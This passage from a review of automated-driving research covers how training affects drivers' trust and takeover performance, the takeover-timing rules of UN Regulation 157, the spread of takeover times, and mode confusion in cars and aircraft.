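| After becoming warier of everything | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |

Both kinds of training raise the share of necessary takeovers that drivers make to 80%, but the second does so only by making them suspicious of the car in general. These drivers would be safer in the dangerous scenes, but they might soon stop using the system in scenes it handles well.

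### What happens when researchers supply the information

People who have driven with a system for longer may both know it better and trust it more, so surveys cannot separate the effects of knowledge from those of experience. In experiments, researchers can control what participants learn before they drive.

Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied 51 people in a driving simulator for *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*. Each person drove the same motorway route three times within six weeks, with identical cruise control. Before the first drive, one group read a correct description of the system, another read an idealised version that left out its problems, and a third read about problems that never occurred.

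With experience, all three groups' understanding of the system became more accurate. But people tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. This is a serious weakness in any warning about a rare failure, because most drivers will go months or years without encountering the failure.

The description did affect trust, which grew steadily among the correctly informed drivers and kept falling among those whose description had left out the problems. Lee and colleagues (2020), in a Japanese simulator study that the Department for Transport reviewed, also found that people lost less trust after the system reached one of its limits if they had received detailed information about such failures beforehand. This is a good reason to be honest with buyers, who might otherwise abandon a useful system after its first mistake. However, information about limits can help preserve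 trust after a failure without necessarily making drivers more careful.

An experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, published in 2026, compared two ways of framing the information. The researchers randomly assigned 55 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation to three groups. Twenty received only basic instructions, 15 also learned how the system sensed and controlled the car, and 20 learned where it might perform badly and what to do about it. Everyone then had a 15-minute automated motorway drive that ended in a takeover.

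Drivers who had learned about limitations reacted more slowly than those who had learned about capabilities, although the researchers had expected them to react fastest. Neither group differed significantly from the drivers with basic instructions. A quarter of an hour of good driving raised trust in all three groups, and the type of instruction made no difference to the rise. Drivers whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering. The groups were small and the drive was short, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

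The drivers who learned about capabilities also monitored the car's display more. Information may therefore affect where people look, even when it barely changes their trust.

### Teaching the driver's job instead of the car's faults

A practical drawback of a list of limitations is its length. It might include sharp bends, faded lines, low sun, roadworks and stationary vehicles, and the driver has to remember the right item at the right moment. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested an alternative she called responsibility-focused training, which emphasises the driver's own job when using the system.

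DeGuzman surveyed North American drivers and found that, among those who had used driver assistance, knowing its limitations had no significant effect on trust or intended reliance. She then made two training videos, one about limitations and one about responsibility, and compared them online using dashcam clips and measures that included *d′*. The videos produced few differences, and the significant ones were unfavorable to the limitation-focused video. In interviews, some people who had never used driver assistance suggested that learning about its limitations had made them less interested in trying it.

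That loss of interest could be good or bad. A driver who never switches on a Level 2 system cannot over-rely on it, but if the system would have made their driving safer, the training has only replaced misuse with disuse.

The last study used a driving simulator and gave clearer results. The car had an attention monitor that reminded drivers to keep their eyes on the road, so any benefit from training had to be in addition to the effect of the reminders. Drivers with responsibility-focused training took fewer long glances at a secondary task and took over sooner when a conflict seemed to be developing. DeGuzman found no such benefit from limitation-focused training.

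A likely explanation is that the advice to keep watching, because that is the driver's job, applies all the time. Drivers can follow it without first recognising a faded lane line as one of the limits listed in the manual, and it also covers failures that nobody thought to list. DeGuzman describes the support for her approach as preliminary, and a simulator session cannot show whether drivers still follow the advice after six months.

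Other research suggests that drivers can learn about limits if they practise responding to them. In *Improving Drivers' Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Ebadi (2020) built a training program, run on an ordinary computer, about situations in which a Level 2 system reaches the edge of its ODD. The program let drivers make a mistake, explained how to avoid it, and let them try again until they had mastered the skill. Ebadi used a driving simulator to compare the program with reading a user manual and with placebo training.

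Drivers who had used the program took back control more successfully than the other two groups and were more aware of their situation. They had practised recognising the limit and acting on it, while those who read the manual had only learned that it existed. Whether the benefit would last is less certain, because a simulator study can present several limits in one visit, while an owner may go weeks without meeting one.

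Driving on real roads may also reduce over-reliance. The Department for Transport's review describes a study by Walker and colleagues (2018) in which people trusted a Level 2 car less after driving it on the road, even in situations they had not met, such as a deer crossing the road. Drivers may learn from a first drive how much the car leaves to them. The review also has evidence that trust tends to rise with longer use, sometimes beyond what the system's abilities justify, so a good test drive would not protect a driver indefinitely.

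### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In all of these studies, a driver who responds badly might have forgotten the system's limit or failed to look. But in the test-track experiments described in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), some drivers crashed while looking straight at the hazard.

The 106 drivers in the three experiments supervised automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had tried to prepare drivers for such an event with explicit instructions about the system's limitations and the driver's duty to supervise it, and with reminders to keep them supervising.

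The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the path ahead and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. Given the sample size, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 39%.

Some of these drivers may have thought a garbage bag was harmless, or assumed that nobody would let them have a serious accident on a test track, so it is risky to apply the 28% to real roads. The result still shows that instructions and visual attention are not enough, since these drivers had plenty of both and did not act.

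According to the researchers, the drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, and did not understand that they had to act themselves. If they are right, a camera that checks the driver's eyes could detect perfect attention right up to impact. The researchers concluded that designers should either stop depending on the driver or make the driver's role unmistakable.

### Why knowing a limit does not predict a failure

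A driver who knows that "the system may not brake for stationary vehicles" still doesn't know whether it will brake for the one ahead. If the car brakes correctly for 99 stationary vehicles out of 100, a driver who knows about the limit can reasonably expect it to brake on any given occasion. Acting on that expectation is still dangerous, because the one failure could kill someone.

Waiting to see what the car does can also use up the time the driver needs to brake. Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, when the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals an obstacle 100 metres away. A driver who takes one second to react travels 25 metres before touching the brakes. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, then takes another 39 metres. The driver must therefore decide to brake while the obstacle is still at least 64 metres away, which leaves about 1.4 seconds after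 it appears.

Now suppose that the automation normally starts braking 60 metres from an obstacle, and the driver waits until then to see whether it will. If it doesn't, the driver takes one second to react, which leaves 35 metres for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 29 km/h. The driver knew the limit, saw the obstacle and reacted at a normal speed, but braked too late because they waited for the automation to brake first.

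The numbers are invented, but the example shows why better knowledge of the system's limits may not prevent this kind of crash. To be safe, the driver would have to brake or steer before knowing whether the automation had failed, and usually the system would have been about to respond correctly. After enough unnecessary interventions, many people would presumably wait a little longer before stepping in.

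Limits that a driver can see coming, such as toll booths, are easier to handle because the driver can switch the feature off in advance without guessing what the car will do. Telling drivers about limits is therefore most likely to help with clear condition limits, such as a type of road or the end of a motorway. It can help much less with performance limits, where the same feature handles one stationary car and misses the next. A display that changes with the situation might help with some performance limits, but only if the car can detect that it is in difficulty.

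### Railway signallers who understood more and intervened less

Drivers usually get a few minutes of instruction, so their results might not apply to people who understand a system well. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied railway signallers in Britain who had all used Automated Route Setting for at least five years. This system sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which trains should go first when some are late. Signallers watch it and can set a route themselves when they disagree with what they expect it to do.

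The researchers observed 21 signallers at work in four signalling centres and recorded what each was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes. The signallers then completed a questionnaire about the automation. For the main analysis, the researchers kept 19 signallers and compared those who intervened most with those who intervened least on similar workstations.

The signallers who intervened less trusted the automation more and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. If intervening less counts as relying more, greater understanding went with greater reliance, whereas the warnings in a manual are meant to reduce reliance.

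Much of the evidence suggests that this reliance was appropriate. The signallers all agreed that the automation performed well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption, which is the kind of distinction that well-calibrated trust requires. Balfe and colleagues observed them mostly in normal running, when the signallers had good reason to leave the automation alone. All the signallers kept up routine monitoring, and none left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

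One questionnaire answer is harder to describe as calibrated trust. Signallers who intervened less were also more likely to feel certain that the automation would cope even when they had no reason to expect it to. Signallers who spent more time on things other than signalling had more faith in decisions they were unsure about, and Balfe and colleagues warned that this could lead to complacency.

The study could not settle the matter because it did not measure whether the interventions were necessary or whether the signallers missed any bad decisions. It also measured how well people *thought* they understood the automation, and DeGuzman and Donmez found that this kind of confidence is associated with trust even when tested knowledge is not. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Balfe and colleagues compared answers to 19 statements across monitoring, intervention and quiet time,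 and found nine significant differences in 57 comparisons, where about three would be expected by chance alone.

Calibrated trust is still the more likely explanation for most of the signallers' behaviour. They had years of practice, had seen the automation perform poorly during disruption, and usually had more than a second or two to correct a decision. A new owner of a Level 2 car has none of these advantages and cannot get them from a manual.

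## How control passes to a person when a limit is reached

The driver of a Level 3 car, who may have been watching a film, gets a few seconds' notice to take over, whereas a railway signaller usually has time to think before overruling the automation.

Suppose such a car is travelling along a motorway at 130 km/h when it starts to rain more heavily than its ODD allows. The car has to detect this and issue a takeover request. The driver then looks up, works out what is happening, takes hold of the wheel and steers or brakes. If the driver does nothing, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre and stops. Each step takes time, and at 130 km/h the car covers 36 metres every second.

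### Detecting the edge of the ODD

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for Level 3 motorway systems, called automated lane keeping systems in the regulation. The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited speed to 60 km/h. The amended text of January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

The regulation separates planned events from unplanned ones. Planned events are known in advance. If the ODD ends at a motorway exit, the car can use its position on a digital map to track the remaining distance. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. A map may not show any of these, so the car has to detect them with its sensors. Low sun is a particular problem because it can blind the camera that the car might use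 to detect it.

The car needs a threshold to act on a sensor reading. A European Commission draft on automated urban shuttles (2021) listed several, including minimum visibility in fog, maximum rainfall and wind speed, and minimum and maximum brightness.

Regulation 157 requires the system to lower its maximum speed when weather or poor sensor performance makes this necessary. A car may therefore slow down in light rain and ask the driver to take over only when slowing is no longer enough.

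### Choosing a threshold

An invented example shows why the threshold is hard to choose. Suppose the ODD allows up to 2.5 mm of rain an hour, and the errors in the car's estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm an hour. The true rainfall is either 1.8 mm an hour, which is inside the ODD, or 3 mm an hour, which is outside it.

| Car requests a takeover above | Chance of missing the heavier rain | Chance of a needless request in the lighter rain |
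|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mm an hour | 2% | 34% |
| 2.5 mm an hour | 16% | 8% |
| 3.0 mm an hour | 50% | 1% |

A miss usually only delays the exit, because the car will soon take another reading. Lowering the threshold reduces late exits but causes more needless ones. A better sensor can reduce both. If the typical error were half as large, a threshold of 2.4 mm would bring both chances below 1%.

Needless requests are a bigger problem when the lighter rain is much more common. If 90 readings in 100 come from the lighter rain and 10 from the heavier, the 2.0 mm threshold produces about 31 needless requests and 10 necessary ones. Drivers would learn that three requests in four were needless. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that drivers may also ignore requests that come too early because they take them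 for false alarms.

Another problem is that rain hovering around the limit can trigger repeated takeover requests. Suppose the car's readings, one a minute, are 2.3, 2.6, 2.4, 2.7, 2.4, 2.6, 2.1, 1.8 and 1.4 mm an hour. With a single threshold of 2.5, a driver who switched the feature back on whenever it became available would get three takeover requests in five minutes.

Engineers can prevent this by setting separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering, which they call hysteresis. If the car requests a takeover above 2.5 but doesn't offer the feature again until the reading drops below 1.5, the same shower produces one request. The drawback is that the driver has to drive for several minutes when the feature would have been within its ODD.

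### The timing rules of Regulation 157

After issuing a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand", the system must keep driving. It may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it. The request must include a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, and it must intensify within 4 seconds. Any film playing on the car's built-in screen must stop immediately.

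The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request began before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once. During the manoeuvre, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, apart from very short jolts to get the driver's attention. The table converts these times into distances for a car that holds its speed until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes at that rate.

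| Speed | Travelled in 4 seconds | Travelled in 10 seconds | Needed to stop | Total from request to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 90 km/h | 100 m | 250 m | 78 m | 328 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

Before a planned event, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop by the time it reaches the event, even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the end of the ODD, or further if the car brakes more gently. This is easy to arrange with a map.

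For an unplanned event, the car has to issue the request as soon as it detects the event, which may be too late to give the driver 10 seconds. If it detects a bank of fog 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h, it will reach the fog in 5.5 seconds. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, would slow the car to about 81 km/h by the time it reached the fog, but would delay its arrival by only 1.3 seconds. The system therefore has to be able to drive in the fog for a few seconds. A manufacturer can allow for this by setting the limits of the ODD some way short of the conditions in which the system can no longer drive safely.

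The system is mostly responsible for handling sudden obstacles. The regulation requires it to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates, and to brake or swerve in an emergency without waiting for the driver. Many takeover experiments instead give the driver a few seconds to avoid a blocked lane. Their results help explain how people respond, but the handovers they test are harsher than those a driver would normally face under the regulation.

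### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the start of the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They often count steering as deliberate once the steering angle exceeds 2 degrees, and braking once the pedal is more than 10% of the way down.

That definition comes from Gold and colleagues, whose 2013 simulator experiment set the pattern for much later work. According to Liang and colleagues, the cars travelled at 120 km/h and drivers had a time budget of 5 or 7 seconds before the car reached its limit. They took over after an average of 2.10 seconds with the shorter budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one.

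Drivers given more time took over later but still had more time left. With the 5-second budget, the average driver would be 97 metres from the limit when taking over and would have to brake at about 5.7 metres per second squared to stop before it. With the 7-second budget, the distance would be 137 metres and the braking about 4.1 metres per second squared. Under Regulation 157, braking by the system above 5 metres per second squared counts as emergency braking, so by that standard the extra two seconds would reduce the stop from emergency braking to firm braking. Even so, Gold and colleagues found that drivers with 7 seconds had little awareness of the situation around them.

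The largest synthesis is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), by a different team from the two Zhang groups described earlier. It covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. This standard deviation reflects differences between the averages for each experimental condition, so it understates how much individual drivers differ. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

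Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is the fairest way to isolate a cause.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 seconds |
| Watching or reading something without holding it | +0.29 seconds |
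| Being able to anticipate the request (few studies) | −0.54 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 seconds |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | −1.41 seconds |

A slower takeover is not always worse, because people with more time may use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. The effect of a longer time budget may therefore reflect motivation more than ability. This might also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although older people generally process information more slowly.

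In most of the studies, each participant took part in several conditions, often with repeated takeovers. This practice probably makes the published average takeover times shorter than a new owner's would be. An owner whose car rarely reaches its limits may respond more like a participant taking over for the first time.

Simulators may instead overstate takeover times. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. They advise caution in applying simulator times to the road. However, road records are hard to compare with experiments because the drivers and their tasks may have been very different.

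### When there is no hurry

Most of these experiments tested urgent takeovers. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers with no imminent danger, as when a car approaches its planned exit. It found little earlier research on such takeovers, even though they would be more frequent than urgent ones.

Eureka, an engineering magazine, describes the experiment in *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and at that speed the car travelled about 60 metres during the fastest takeover and 800 during the slowest. Drivers were slower on average with the distracting task, and their times varied more.

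Under Regulation 157, a car at 70 mph could start its minimal risk manoeuvre 10 seconds after a takeover request and stop about 8 seconds later. The slowest driver in the experiment would have taken over roughly 8 seconds after the car had stopped. That driver might well have responded sooner if the request had become more insistent after 4 seconds, and nothing in the simulated traffic required a quick response. Still, a system that gives a mild request and then relies on the driver to respond may have to wait a long time.

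### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Designers who plan for the average driver leave out the people most likely to crash. In a 2017 University of Southampton press release about the same experiment, *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the researchers urged designers to consider the range of takeover times as well as the average.

Takeover times are usually right-skewed, meaning that most people respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. The next table uses a log-normal distribution, which has this shape, for three invented groups of drivers. Each group takes 3 seconds on average.

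| Standard deviation | Slower than 7 seconds | Slower than 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| 2 seconds | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 seconds | 7.6% | 3.1% |

The first and last groups have the same average, but in a fleet that made 10 million handovers a year, the first would take more than 10 seconds about 540 times and the last more than 300,000 times.

Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average response times also had a larger spread of times, with a correlation of 0.82. Anything that slows people down, such as holding a phone, is therefore likely to make the slowest responses even slower.

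However, the published average response times have a serious gap, because researchers left out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may depend on extremely rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and say their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget. An experiment with 20 or 30 alert volunteers is unlikely to include even one such case.

### Whether a longer budget is the answer

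The obvious remedy is to give all drivers more time to take over. Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. For ten of them, they subtracted the average takeover time from the recommended budget and found a mean difference of 6 seconds. They call this the takeover buffer, the time left after taking over to steer, brake and settle into the drive.

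That figure depends heavily on which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those researchers might have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them.

Giving drivers more time to take over probably stops helping at some point. One experiment tested time budgets of up to 60 seconds and recommended 10. Liang and colleagues argue that very long budgets stop improving safety and may make drivers less alert, since a takeover request with no visible cause looks like a mistake. But in another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, so the best budget may depend on the driver and on whether the aim is comfort, safety or smooth traffic.

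Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive time budget. The car would predict how long this driver will take to respond in this situation, add a buffer, and issue the takeover request that far ahead. For a planned exit, this could help a driver who is slow to put down a laptop. It can't help much in a sudden fog bank, because the car has little time before it reaches its limit.

### Taking the wheel before understanding the road

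A driver can grab the wheel by reflex before knowing what is in the next lane. In studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, the time drivers needed to get physically ready changed little from one scenario to another, which suggests that this step is mostly automatic. Understanding the situation takes longer and depends more on the traffic.

Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite 2024 on-road research in which drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to its level in ordinary driving. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 542 metres in that time. It covers 98 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so a driver could be in control for more than 400 metres before looking at the road normally again.

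A fast takeover can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues describe studies in which people with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) describes a scenario with the opposite error, in which the driver takes over while the car is changing lanes where the markings are missing, but steers too little to follow the lane. The paper presents a way to test for this error but does not measure how often it happens.

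Regulation 157 partly accounts for the fact that a driver can touch the controls without being aware of the road. If a driver responds to a request to take over just by holding the wheel, the system may hand over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This check is sensible, but the test-track crashes described earlier showed that a driver can look straight at a hazard and still not act.

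### Predicting who is ready

If a car could predict that its driver would be slow to take over, it could issue the takeover request earlier. Several studies from 2026 suggest that the car should monitor the road ahead as well as the driver.

Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, put people in a driving simulator with two kinds of hazard, a moving pedestrian and a crash blocking the road. Participants met each hazard under three conditions: with no other task, during a conversation, and during a memory task. The researchers recorded steering, braking, heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity and participants' ratings of their workload.

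The type of hazard had the largest effect on how people controlled the car. They took longer over their manoeuvres, and varied more, when the hazard was a pedestrian than when it was a crash. A pedestrian, unlike a stationary crash, may speed up, stop or turn back. The other tasks had smaller effects, and the bodily measurements were less consistent.

Phones can still be harmful. Neither task required people to look away from the road or hold anything. The 2019 meta-analysis had also found little effect from purely mental tasks, and the large delays came from handheld devices. Together, the two studies suggest that detecting a phone in the driver's hand would be more useful than trying to measure how hard the driver is thinking.

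Liang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their comparison of possible predictors. They consider steering wheel and pedal signals well tested, along with information about traffic and road conditions. They find heart rate and other bodily signals promising but prone to interference. Their verdict on gaze-tracking cameras is less clear, because in the text they describe the signals as ready for use, but in the table they rate them as still emerging.

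Regulation 157 requires the system to confirm from at least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, that the driver has been available within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it has to warn the driver, then issue a takeover request after no more than 15 seconds of warning. If a driver fell asleep just after the system had confirmed both signs, a system that used all the time allowed would not start its minimal risk manoeuvre for at least 55 seconds. A car at 130 km/h would travel almost 2 kilometres in that time. The car is still driving itself during those 55 seconds, so the delay is mainly dangerous if the car also reaches the edge of its ODD.

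### When nobody takes over

The hard shoulder may be the safest place to stop in a minimal risk manoeuvre, if the car can reach it. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, though normally not in its first 3 seconds. Slower systems may have to stop in their current lane.

The word "minimal" matters because stopping is not necessarily safe. A car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle for the traffic behind it, and heavy rain or fog may make it harder to see. The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts, which gives other drivers some warning.

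The driver can still take over at any point while the car is slowing down. If the car stops first, the system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until the engine is restarted. An ordinary handover must end in manual driving, without a lesser assistance feature taking over automatically. This should leave less doubt about what the car is still doing.

### Handovers without a request

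Drivers sometimes take control without a takeover request. In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams, using a car in which a hidden driver simulated a Level 3 system. The assessors received 88 takeover requests and took control another 43 times without one, sometimes to deal with merging traffic or keep up with the flow.

The researchers concluded that using Level 3 safely requires active monitoring, which would undermine its purpose. But they had told the assessors to monitor the system and to take over whenever they felt it necessary. The assessors also knew that the automation was simulated, and they judge other people's driving for a living. An ordinary owner watching a film would probably be much less vigilant.

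At Level 2, the driver is expected to take over without being asked. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and its more ambitious Level 2 system, then called FSD Beta. They described switching the systems off in bad weather, on curves and where lane markings were missing, often because they expected the car to make a mistake. Sometimes the systems switched themselves off instead.

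The interviews show that many drivers recognise limits and act on them, but they can't show how often drivers fail to, because people are unlikely to report a limit they never noticed. Nordhoff also recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of participants were men, so they may have been unusually interested in how the systems work.

In the meta-analysis, takeover times averaged 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at higher levels. The Level 2 participants were supposed to be watching the road and were less likely to be doing something else. Their faster response depends on their actually watching. Within the same studies, drivers who received a request to take over responded 0.58 seconds faster than those who had to notice the problem for themselves.

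Even 2.14 seconds, the average for Level 2 drivers, may be barely enough. In the earlier example of a car at 90 km/h with an obstacle 100 metres ahead, the driver must be braking hard within about 2.4 seconds of the obstacle appearing. That leaves the average driver about 0.3 seconds to spare. Many slower drivers would hit the obstacle, because a Level 2 car that has failed to detect it will neither alert the driver nor stop by itself.

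## Confusion about which mode is active and who is responsible

A driver who wrongly believes the car is steering sees no reason to take over, however fast their reactions are. This kind of mode confusion is possible in any car with more than one driving mode. Some cars now have one mode in which the driver holds the wheel and watches the road, another in which the driver only watches, and a third in which the driver can do something else, and a driver may use all three in a single traffic jam.

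### How pilots lost track of their automation

Researchers first studied mode confusion in aircraft. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods traced it to newer autopilots that could also change mode by themselves, for instance on reaching a chosen altitude. In simpler machines, only the operator changed the mode, so operators who remembered their last command knew which mode was active. With the newer autopilots, a pilot could end up in the wrong mode just by failing to notice a change.

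In *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, Kim (2024) writes that pilots were left asking what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Kim expects drivers to have more trouble than pilots, because drivers usually know less about their automation.

In July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The captain at the controls was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him. The airport's radio glide path was out of service, and the aircraft was too high. The crew had already entered an altitude above the aircraft's in case they had to abandon the landing, so when the captain selected an autopilot mode for changing altitude, the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

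This also changed the mode of the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed. It went into "HOLD", in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and no longer controls the speed. The captain believed the autothrottle would add power if the aircraft became too slow. The crew had aimed for 137 knots, but the speed fell to about 103. They tried to abandon the landing only seconds before the aircraft hit a sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

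The US National Transportation Safety Board (2014), in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, found that the crew of Asiana Flight 214 had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, and monitored the airspeed poorly. It listed two contributing factors, the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. The pilots' displays showed the autothrottle mode, "HOLD", throughout. They also showed the falling airspeed, so mode confusion was only part of the cause.

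### Finding the mismatch on paper

*Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002) describes Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann's method for finding potential mode confusion before anyone flies or drives the machine. The analyst first diagrams the machine's states and every event that moves it from one to another. A second diagram shows the machine as the operator understands it from the manual, training and display. The analyst also decides which differences between states matter for the operator's task.

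The analyst then applies the same events to both diagrams and looks for any sequence after which they differ in a way that matters. The analyst can also use this method to find changes the operator does not know about, and changes the operator expects but the machine will not make.

Suppose a car has three modes. In manual mode, the driver does everything. In supervised mode, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver holds the wheel and watches the road. In unsupervised mode, the driver may let go and look away until the car issues a takeover request. The table shows how this car changes modes.

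| Change | Trigger | What the driver sees | Who must watch the road afterwards | Easy to miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual to supervised | Driver presses a button | Green symbol appears | Driver | No |
| Supervised to manual | Driver presses the button again | Green symbol goes out | Driver | No |
| Supervised to manual | Driver brakes for traffic | Green symbol goes out, no sound | Driver | **Yes** |
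| Supervised to manual | Lane markings fade | Green symbol goes out, no sound | Driver | **Yes** |
| Manual or supervised to unsupervised | Car offers the mode and driver holds a button for two seconds | Symbol turns blue | Car | **Yes**, if the driver lets go too soon and nothing changes |
| Unsupervised to manual | Takeover request, then driver grips the wheel and presses the button | Alarm, then the symbol goes out | Driver | **Yes**, if the driver expects supervised mode |
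| Unsupervised to manual | Driver grips the wheel and brakes without a request | Blue symbol goes out | Driver | No |

Suppose the owner holds two beliefs that are reasonable but wrong for this car: that braking only slows it, and that a takeover request returns it to its previous mode.

The owner is in supervised mode and brakes for a lorry. The car switches to manual, but the owner thinks it is still steering. At 110 km/h, a car pointing one degree off course drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. With 80 centimetres to spare on each side, it crosses the lane line in 1.5 seconds. An owner with both hands on the wheel might feel the steering go slack, but one with a single finger on it might not.

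Another day, the owner releases the button after one second instead of two. The car stays in supervised mode, but the owner thinks it is in unsupervised mode and picks up a phone, so nobody is watching the road. The opposite error is usually safer, because an owner who mistakes unsupervised mode for supervised mode watches the road unnecessarily.

If a car has *n* modes, ranked by how much of the driving the car does, a driver can mistake the active mode for one in which the car does more in *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways. There is one such possible mistake with two modes, three with three modes and 28 with eight. Some of these mistakes are far more likely than others.

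### A BMW with eight functions

van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, used a similar approach on a real car. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and were looking for a way to include mode confusion in the tests that a car must pass before sale. They drew diagrams of a BMW 740d from its owner's manual and then drove it on roads around Düsseldorf to see whether the car behaved as the diagrams predicted.

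The manual describes eight functions or modes, ranging from driving with no assistance to Personal Pilot, a Level 3 feature that works in motorway queues at up to 60 km/h. Two Level 2 modes in between have similar names. Assisted Driving Mode requires hands on the wheel, while Assisted Driving Mode Plus allows the driver to let go but not look away.

After reading the manual, the researchers expected the car to switch to the hands-free Plus mode by itself when conditions allowed. On the road, the display showed that the mode was "ready", but the car switched only when the driver let go of the wheel. A driver who gets into the habit of letting go without checking for the "ready" symbol could be left in a mode that requires hands on the wheel.

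According to the manual, green lights on the steering wheel should also have shown when either mode was active. The researchers had enabled this option, but the lights came on only for takeover requests.

The most revealing incident came at the end of a short period in Personal Pilot. The traffic ahead pulled away, and the car immediately asked the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor while touching the wheel lightly, but the car did not respond because it accepts the accelerator as a takeover only if the driver is also holding the wheel properly. For a moment, he thought he had taken control, but the car was still in Level 3.

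The car was following the UN rules for Level 3 systems, which require this combination to prevent accidental takeovers. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could at least have prompted the driver to grip the wheel. Other test drivers had no trouble taking over when they did not need to accelerate, so the problem depended on the traffic.

On another drive, the car approached roadworks and displayed a message, without a countdown, that Personal Pilot would end soon. The test driver took this as an early reminder. The takeover request then came suddenly, with a sound and flashing lights, and he responded promptly because he happened to be watching the road.

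These observations show that a manual can give even careful readers the wrong idea of how a car changes modes. But they come from a few test drivers, and the team examined only two of the car's mode changes closely, so they cannot show how often owners make such mistakes.

### Sixteen drivers and two displays

In the Chalmers study, *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) analysed trips by 16 ordinary drivers on a public road in Gothenburg in September 2022. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a real Level 2 system. A driver hidden in the back seat simulated Level 3 by driving the car. All 16 participants had adaptive cruise control in their own cars, and the researchers explained both systems to them before they set off.

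Each person drove for about 45 minutes, half the time with a simple display and half with a more explicit one meant to clarify the driver's responsibilities. The team counted 25 cases of mode confusion among eight of the drivers and attributed 24 of them to misunderstanding what the two systems were for. Ten cases occurred with the simple display and 15 with the explicit one, so the explicit display did not eliminate the confusion. The researchers did not design the study to compare the displays, and a few drivers who repeated the same mistake could account for the difference.

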